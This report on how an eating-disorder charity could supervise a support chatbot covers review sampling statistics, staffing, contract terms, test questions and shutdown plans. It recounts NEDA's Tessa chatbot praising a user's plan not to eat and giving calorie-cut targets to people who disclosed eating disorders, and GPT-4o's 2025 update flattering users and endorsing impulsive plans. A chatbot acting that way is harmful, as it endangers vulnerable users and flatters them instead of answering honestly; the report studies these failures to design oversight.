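| 500 users, at least 8 weeks | Flags, plus 750 random conversations a week (64 hours) | No more than one confirmed serious error in the random sample; the chatbot does no worse than the helpline in the blind comparison |
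| 2,000 users | Flags, plus random, targeted and whole-month samples (104 hours) | No further loosening for a year |

The 15 weeks come from the rule of three. If reviewers catch 80% of serious errors and find none in 3,750 conversations, the rule puts the serious error rate below 1 in 1,000. With 50 users, that would mean at most one serious error a month, and staff would be reading every conversation. If reviewers also find none in the second stage's random sample, the combined results put the upper limit for the full service at about four serious errors a week. If they find one, the limit is about six.

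These are upper limits, and a chatbot that passes will probably do better than them. A chatbot with a true error rate of 1 in 1,000 would pass the first stage's error test only 5% of the time. A chatbot would need an error rate of about 1 in 10,000 to have a three-in-four chance of passing.

If staff find one serious error in the first stage, the charity can repair the fault and keep reading until week 24. The specialist must decide whether the repair changed the chatbot so much that the count should restart. Extending the test also gives an unsafe chatbot a second chance to pass, which raises the risk of wrongly approving one at the 1-in-1,000 limit from 5% to about 8%. The charity allows only one extension.

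Each loosening needs a trustee's agreement, like any other relaxed rule. These results require the clinical lead to tighten supervision:

- If the chatbot fails to respond to a suicidal statement or a medical danger, the charity withdraws the affected topic the same day.
- If staff confirm two serious errors in the random samples within four weeks, the charity cuts the service to about 300 users.
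- If reviewers catch fewer than 70% of planted errors in a month, that month's clean conversations don't count.
- If the duty clinician takes more than five minutes to answer over 5% of urgent alerts in a week, the charity shortens its opening hours.

The plan includes a cut to 300 users because the charity couldn't otherwise keep a promise to go back to reading every conversation. Its staff have 104 hours a week for reading, enough for 1,560 conversations, which is about what 300 users produce. People with no other care have priority for the remaining places, and those who lose access get the number of the staffed helpline.

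An alarm that goes off when random samples contain two errors in four weeks is slow to detect a problem. If the true error rate rose to 1 in 300, the alarm would go off within four weeks about 83% of the time, but at 1 in 1,000 it would do so only 25% of the time. The charity therefore also acts on errors it learns about from flags, complaints and targeted reading.

The full service needs this much staff time each week:

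| Work | Amount | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 300 conversations | 20 |
| Targeted sample | 150 conversations | 10 |
| Whole-month reading | 15 users | 20 |
| Flags | About 542 | 54 |
| Duty clinician | 10 hours a day | 70 |
| Total | | 174 |

This comes to 4.6 full-time posts, or about six with a part-time clinical lead, second readers and holiday cover. At £45,000 each, six posts cost £270,000 a year, or £135 per user. If the charity can raise only enough for about three posts and some holiday cover, it will stay at 500 users, with 14 hours of reviewing flags, a random sample of 300 conversations and the same duty clinician.

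## Keeping oversight working when the chatbot changes

The eating-disorder charity's staff will read thousands of conversations before they relax their supervision. If the developer then replaces the language model or adds a feature, the charity could be relying on evidence from a version of the chatbot it no longer uses.

The National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA) in the United States offered a chatbot called Tessa on its website. Researchers had read its conversations for months and tested it in a randomised trial. The company that ran Tessa then changed how it worked, and in May 2023 the chatbot gave dieting advice to people who said they had an eating disorder.

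### How researchers checked the first version

Tessa was a chatbot that took women aged 18 to 30 who were at risk of an eating disorder through eight conversations on subjects such as exercise, bingeing and critical comments. The researchers who developed the course had earlier run a similar one online, which worked better with a human moderator. They hoped a chatbot could do part of the moderator's job for far more people. They wrote Tessa's replies themselves, and a company called X2AI, later renamed Cass, ran the chatbot on its platform.

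Chan, Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues (2022), in *The Challenges in Designing a Prevention Chatbot for Eating Disorders*, describe how seven of them read Tessa's transcripts every month from December 2019 to May 2020. In all, 2,409 users had sent 52,129 comments, and Tessa had sent about 105,000 replies. The reading took at most 60 hours:

60 hours × 3,600 = 216,000 seconds

52,129 + 105,000 = 157,129 lines

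216,000 ÷ 157,129 = about 1.4 seconds a line

Adults read roughly four words a second, so the reviewers had time for five or six words of each line. But they already knew Tessa's scripted replies, and if they skipped those, they had about four seconds for each user comment, which is enough for a short sentence.

At that speed, a reviewer can notice a reply that plainly doesn't fit but would struggle to follow one user's eating over several weeks. The team also had no scoring guide and did not measure whether reviewers agreed, so nobody knows what share of the faults the reviewers caught.

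They did catch some serious errors. Tessa asked users when they had felt best about their bodies, and one replied, "When I was underweight and could see my bones". Tessa called it "awesome" that the user could recognise a moment of confidence and offered to help them feel that way more often. Another user, asked to set a small goal for healthy eating, wrote "Don't eat", and Tessa told them to pat themselves on the back.

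The crisis software made the opposite mistake. A user wrote that negative conversations about her body were "only hurting myself", and Tessa asked whether she had thought about taking her life. She said no, but Tessa kept her in a loop for about ten more lines, until she left. The crisis module activated nine times during the study. Chan and colleagues don't report how many real crises it missed.

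The team replaced most of the automatic praise with neutral wording and chose between replies using software that detects a comment's tone. It switched off trigger phrases that had nothing to do with the course, but kept the crisis module despite its false alarms. From 10 March 2020, after many of these repairs, the reviewers read another 26,305 user comments and found only a few minor errors.

This was a good result, but it depends on what the reviewers counted as an error. After the repair, Tessa answered "Don't eat" by thanking the user for thinking about the question. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that the new reply still didn't address the plan to stop eating. Their review concentrated on bad experiences for users, and users may not experience a polite reply as bad even when it fails to respond to danger.

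Repairs also caused new faults. In mid-January 2020, the team added a reminder for users who had not entered an identification number, and afterwards some people could no longer stop Tessa's messages. One user typed "STOP" and "GO AWAY" but still received another reminder. Chan and colleagues therefore recommend that teams keep reviewing transcripts even after they consider a chatbot finished, and record every change and the reason for it.

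### What the trial tested

The team's randomised trial, *Effectiveness of a chatbot for eating disorders prevention* (2021), assigned 700 women at high risk of an eating disorder to Tessa or a waiting list. Concerns about weight and shape fell slightly further in the Tessa group, by about a fifth of a standard deviation at three and six months. Overall eating-disorder symptoms also improved more at three months, but the difference was no longer significant at six. Tessa made no measurable difference to depression, anxiety or how far women accepted thinness as an ideal.

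The most important result was that, at six months, the odds of remaining free of a clinical eating disorder were 2.13 times as high in the Tessa group as in the waiting-list group. If 80% of the women on the waiting list had stayed free of one, for example, nearly 90% of those in the Tessa group would have.

A chatbot can fail even after a randomised trial, and Burger and Ghosh cite Tessa as proof. But the trial tested a chatbot with prewritten replies, and the one that failed could write its own. Sharp and colleagues point out that nobody can assume a chatbot's results will still hold after a software upgrade.

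### The new feature and two early warnings

NEDA put Tessa on its website in February 2022 for visitors who were at risk of an eating disorder but did not seem to have one already. Later that year, Cass added generative AI to its chatbots, including Tessa, according to The Wall Street Journal's *How a Chatbot Went Rogue* (2023). The change allowed Tessa to compose answers that no researcher had seen. Michiel Rauws, Cass's chief executive, described it as part of a "systems upgrade" with an "enhanced question and answer feature".

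Rauws said Cass restricted the feature to authoritative sources and added disclaimers to its answers. Neither safeguard suited these users, because reputable medical sources recommend a calorie deficit to people who need to lose weight.

The feature also made the researchers' quick review method unworkable, because they had been able to skip Tessa's replies only because they had written them. If 105,000 generated replies averaged 25 words each, just reading them at four words a second would take about 180 hours, three times as long as the team spent on both sides of the conversation.

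The first known warning came in October 2022. Monika Ostroff, who ran an eating-disorder organisation in Massachusetts, had screenshots in which Tessa told her to choose "healthy" snacks such as fruit instead of a bag of chips. KFF Health News' *What Does a Chatbot Know About Eating Disorders* recounts that NEDA passed them on and the advice soon disappeared. Rauws said the text was prewritten and had nothing to do with generative AI. Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, who had led the research team, said the team did not write it.

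Rauws described a second incident, in early 2023. He said NEDA reported that an answer, this time from the generative feature, had broken its guidelines, and that Cass dealt with it at once. He gave no details, citing the user's privacy. Liz Thompson, NEDA's chief executive, said she didn't know which incident he meant.

### Closing the helpline

As these problems appeared, NEDA was preparing to close its staffed helpline. About six paid employees and up to 200 volunteers ran it, and nearly 70,000 people had used it the previous year. The paid staff voted four to none to form a union, according to the official count in the NLRB's *National Eating Disorders Association* (2023), a US labour board case page. On 31 March 2023, NEDA told the staff their jobs would end, and the chair of its board spoke of "a transition to Tessa" around 1 June.

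NEDA denied that the union influenced its decision and cited rising demand, more callers in crisis and greater legal liability. The helpline did have serious problems. It could not respond immediately to 46% of first contacts, and some people waited six to 11 days for a reply. But Tessa was a course for people at risk, and many helpline callers were already ill.

Thompson later said that the announcements had "conflated" two separate decisions and that NEDA never meant to suggest Tessa could offer the same human connection. But in her March email to volunteers, she had called Tessa "a moderated, fully automated resource", according to WYSU's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023). A reader could reasonably have taken "moderated" to mean that a person was monitoring it.

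One volunteer, Faith Fischetti, tried Tessa after she received that email. She asked it questions she often heard on the helpline, and it gave her unrelated links. Volunteers like her could have been excellent testers because they knew what people asked.

### The weekend of the screenshots

NPR reported the helpline's closure on 24 May, and the news led many people to try Tessa over the Memorial Day weekend. One was Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had struggled with an eating disorder for years. In a 35-minute exchange, Tessa suggested that she lose one to two pounds a week, eat 500 to 1,000 fewer calories a day than she burned, track her intake and weigh herself daily. According to Gizmodo's *Eating Disorder Helpline Takes Down Chatbot After Its Advice Goes Horribly Wrong*, Maxwell said Tessa gave this advice even after she disclosed an eating disorder.

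Others got the same advice. Alexis Conason, a psychologist who treats eating disorders, told the chatbot Tessa that she had gained weight and hated her body, and that her therapist had advised against weight loss because of her eating disorder. Tessa recommended more exercise and a "healthy and sustainable" approach to losing weight, and gave her a number when she asked how many calories to cut.

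NEDA at first publicly denied the problem. The Daily Dot's *‘This robot causes harm’* (2023) reports that Sarah Chase, NEDA's vice president for communications, called Maxwell's account "a flat out lie" on Instagram. Chase had earlier assured Gizmodo that Tessa "can't go off script". She apologised briefly after Maxwell sent screenshots, then deleted her comments. NEDA took Tessa down on 30 May, less than 24 hours after receiving the screenshots.

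Thompson said that people exchanged 25,000 messages with Tessa that weekend and Cass judged about 25 of them unhealthy, according to The Wall Street Journal's *A Chatbot Was Designed to Help Prevent Eating Disorders* (2023). That rate, about one in 1,000, isn't a reliable estimate of Tessa's everyday error rate, because many visitors were deliberately asking about weight loss. Cass also did the counting itself, and the Journal doesn't explain how.

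NEDA's figures were inconsistent. Thompson told Gizmodo that more than 2,500 people had used Tessa before the reports, but told the Journal that 5,200 had used it without complaint. But Ostroff had complained seven months earlier. If someone had kept a single register of users and complaints, NEDA could have given more reliable figures.

### Who knew, and what did the contract allow?

The organisations involved still disagree about the most important facts:

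| Question | NEDA | Cass | The researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the agreement allow generative AI? | No, it left "zero opportunity for generative programming" | Yes, the upgrade was part of the contract | They built and tested only prewritten replies |
| Did NEDA know about the upgrade? | No, and it would have refused | NEDA reported an answer from the new feature in early 2023 | Fitzsimmons-Craft was no longer involved in developing Tessa |
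| Where did the diet advice come from? | Its experts would never have scripted such advice | The October snack advice was prewritten; the early 2023 answer was generated | Their team did not write the snack advice |

NEDA also changed its explanation. At first, Thompson spoke of a "bug", and NEDA told Cheddar News that someone had hacked the chatbot. NEDA later blamed Cass's upgrade. When the Journal first asked Rauws whether Tessa had generative features, he did not say, but he confirmed soon afterwards that it did.

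The contract does not appear to be public, so outsiders can't settle the first dispute. Both sides could be partly right about the second. Someone at NEDA may have reported a strange answer without realising that it was generated rather than prewritten, because the two look the same on a screen.

Futurism's *We were not consulted about that, and we did not authorize that* argues that NEDA shares the blame whatever Cass did, because NEDA offered Tessa to its visitors. This is a fair judgement of a deployer's role. An organisation that promises the public that its chatbot cannot go off script needs a way to check that this is still true.

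### What happened afterwards

Thompson said Tessa would stay offline until NEDA and the original researchers had revalidated all its content, and it does not appear to have returned. Nobody seems to have published a full investigation or established how many people received dieting advice before the holiday weekend, or whether the advice harmed them. Sharp and colleagues argued soon after the shutdown that teams should disclose such failures as openly as researchers report disappointing trial results.

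The union dispute ended without a ruling. The labour board's case page, *NEDA* (NLRB, 2023), records a charge filed against the organisation in April 2023 and withdrawn on 31 May. The same day, the board approved the withdrawal of a second charge, filed in May.

Members of the research team went on to study a chatbot with the narrower aim of encouraging people to seek care. In *Effects of chatbot components to facilitate mental health service*, they randomly assigned 205 people who had screened positive for an eating disorder and were not in treatment to different combinations of four chatbot components.

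### Contract terms on changes

The imaginary charity can avoid a dispute like the one between NEDA and Cass by defining a "change" in its contract. The definition should cover the language model, its instructions, the documents it draws on, its memory, its filters and any new feature. The contract should require the developer to get the charity's written approval before changing any of these, except to block something dangerous in an emergency. The same terms should bind the company that supplies the model.

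American device law offers a useful pattern. The Food and Drug Administration lets a manufacturer submit a "predetermined change control plan", which describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test each one and what risks they carry. Once the agency has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. The charity could agree something similar with its developer:

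| Change | Notice to the charity | Tests before release | Supervision afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correction to fixed wording, such as a new phone number | One day | A second person checks the text | As before |
| New instructions, filter setting or memory length | Two weeks | The full set of test questions | Staff read at least 300 conversations from the affected topics |
| New language model or new ability | Two months | The full set, plus test disclosures that should alert the duty clinician | The charity restarts with 50 users and reads every conversation |
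| Emergency block on a dangerous reply | Within an hour of making it | The question that caused the problem | The full set of test questions within a day |

The measure in the third row is expensive. It will also delay improvements, some of which could make users safer, and the developer may object to it for that reason. The charity can reduce the delay by letting the 50 users try the new version while everyone else stays on the old one. To do this, it also needs the right to keep the old version running for a few months.

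NEDA didn't pay for Tessa, which may have given it less influence over Cass. A charity that accepts free software should still insist on these terms, because repairing the damage would cost far more than the charity saved.

### Updates that nobody announces

A contract can require the developer to disclose changes to the chatbot, but the charity still needs a way to detect any that go undisclosed. This is easy with a scripted chatbot like the original Tessa. The charity keeps the list of approved replies, and software checks every message the chatbot sends against it, allowing for details such as the user's name. The software sends an alert the first time a message doesn't match.

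Such a check could have exposed Tessa's new feature on the first day it answered a user. It would also have flagged the snack advice if, as Fitzsimmons-Craft said, her team had not written it. NEDA would have needed a copy of the transcripts, and the charity should require one in its contract too.

Generative chatbots have no approved list, and a company can change the model without changing its name or appearance. OpenAI did this in April 2025 with GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The company expected the update to be subtle and did not announce it in advance. The new version flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI began to withdraw it within days.

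OpenAI's automatic tests of the update looked good, and so did a trial with a small share of users, but some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI later admitted that its pre-release checks included no specific test for sycophancy. The charity would want to hear from those expert testers, because a model that agrees more readily with its users could start to praise restriction.

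There is little direct evidence about silent updates in health products. When a company doesn't announce an update, outside researchers have no date from which to compare results. But recent work suggests that small changes can matter. Grow Therapy changed how readily its coach took clients' side just by shortening the coach's memory, without replacing the model. Published results can also go out of date quickly. Hanzawa and colleagues had already revised the Japanese chatbot for parents by the time they published their test of it.

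Companies that sell access to language models often offer dated versions, which are meant to stay the same, alongside a general name that points to the newest version. The developer should use a dated version to limit the charity's exposure to changes in the model, and record the version's name with every reply. The companies eventually retire old versions, so the charity will still have to move to a new one at some point.

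### A fixed set of test questions

The charity should keep a set of test questions and ask all of them again before every update, and once a week even if the developer has announced no changes. Several good questions can come from Tessa's history. For example, Upworthy Science's *Can AI chatbots help with eating disorders* reports that Maxwell asked whether there was a way to lose weight safely "without engaging my eating disorder". Others could come from Ostroff's snack, Conason's account of her therapist's advice and the user whose goal was not to eat.

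Each question needs a written standard for passing. A good answer to Conason's message would support her therapist's advice and contain no calorie figure. The set should also include harmless remarks, such as the one about "hurting myself", to check that the chatbot doesn't treat them as emergencies.

Generative chatbots can answer the same question differently each time, so one good answer proves little. If the chatbot gives a dangerous answer in a share *q* of attempts and the charity asks *k* times, then:

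Chance of seeing the fault = 1 − (1 − *q*)ᵏ

If a fault appears in one answer in ten, asking the question five times gives a 41% chance of seeing it. Asking 20 times raises the chance to 88%, and 30 times to 96%. Using several wordings is better than repeating one wording 30 times, because users will phrase the question in their own ways.

Tessa gave a target for cutting calories to at least three of the people who publicly tested it that weekend. A fault so easy to reproduce would probably have appeared in the first few minutes of testing. Randomly sampling ordinary conversations is a much less efficient way to find it. At Cass's rate of one unhealthy message in 1,000, a random sample of 300 messages would contain none about three-quarters of the time.

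With 100 questions and 20 attempts at each, the charity would have 2,000 answers to check. Software can search them for numbers and give them a first grade. Specialists then read every answer it marks as doubtful and 200 of the rest. At one minute each, those 200 take a little over three hours. The charity stops the update if there is any new serious error.

A developer that sees the test questions can train the chatbot to pass them without making it safer in general, so the charity should keep some of them secret. The charity should also add a question after every real complaint. Even a good set covers only the dangers somebody thought of, so staff still have to read real conversations after the update.

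### Complaints that lead to an investigation

Rauws told the Journal that when users pointed out flaws in Tessa, Cass could fix them in less than an hour. But Cass could remove a sentence that quickly without learning how it got there.

Ostroff's complaint in October 2022 was the best opportunity to find out. Either the snack advice was prewritten, as Cass said, and Tessa contained a script that its researchers disowned, or Tessa was already composing answers. Either would have justified taking Tessa offline and checking everything else it could say, seven months before Maxwell's screenshots.

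The charity's clinical lead should therefore investigate every complaint about a possible serious error as a fault in the whole system:

1. Save the conversation and the version of the chatbot that produced it.
2. Find out which script, document, instruction or model led to the reply.
3. Search other users' conversations for similar replies, and contact anyone they may have harmed.
4. Decide in writing whether the topic can stay open in the meantime.
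5. Add the question to the test set, and tell the person who complained what the charity found.

NEDA could have managed the third step. Thompson described the holiday traffic as a 600% increase. If she was comparing it with an ordinary weekend of the same length, Tessa usually exchanged about 3,600 messages over such a weekend. One person spending ten seconds on each could have read them all in ten hours.

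Communications staff shouldn't decide whether a complaint is true, because their job is to protect the organisation's reputation. Chase publicly contradicted Maxwell before seeing her evidence. The charity could reply that it is investigating and ask for screenshots. It should also put a report button beside every chatbot reply, since few distressed users will write to a charity's chief executive.

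### Stopping the chatbot, and who helps users next

NEDA acted within a day of receiving Maxwell's screenshots, which is quick for an organisation returning from a public holiday, but a chatbot can do a lot of harm in a day. Tessa exchanged 25,000 messages over the three-day weekend. If they were spread evenly, that was about 8,300 a day, of which eight would have been unhealthy by Cass's count.

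At the charity, whoever is on duty can switch the chatbot off without asking anyone. The charity should practise switching it off every month and confirm that this works everywhere people can reach the chatbot. During the research period, people used Tessa through text messages and Facebook Messenger, so taking down a web page might not have stopped those conversations.

Staff will hesitate to switch a chatbot off if its users then have nowhere to go. NEDA shut down Tessa two days before it planned to end its own helpline chat. Visitors still had a screening tool and a map of services. According to Gizmodo, they could also text a volunteer at Crisis Text Line, a separate organisation, at any hour.

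Ostroff asked what NEDA would do with all the people who had relied on the helpline. The charity should be able to answer that question before it opens. Its first option is to return to the previous version of the chatbot, if that version doesn't have the same fault. The second is to keep only the fixed wording, so users can still find emergency contacts and explanations that a specialist has approved.

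Some users will need to talk to a person straight away. The full service handles 10,000 conversations in 63 opening hours, or about 159 an hour. If one user in 20 needed this, staff would have about eight people to talk to each hour. At half an hour each, those conversations would keep four staff busy, but the charity has one duty clinician.

The charity could train its support workers to take calls during a shutdown and arrange for a staffed eating-disorder helpline to take the rest. It should ask the helpline how many extra callers it can manage, and tell it as soon as the chatbot stops. The duty clinician would first phone users with unresolved alerts, then those who were having a worrying conversation when the chatbot stopped.
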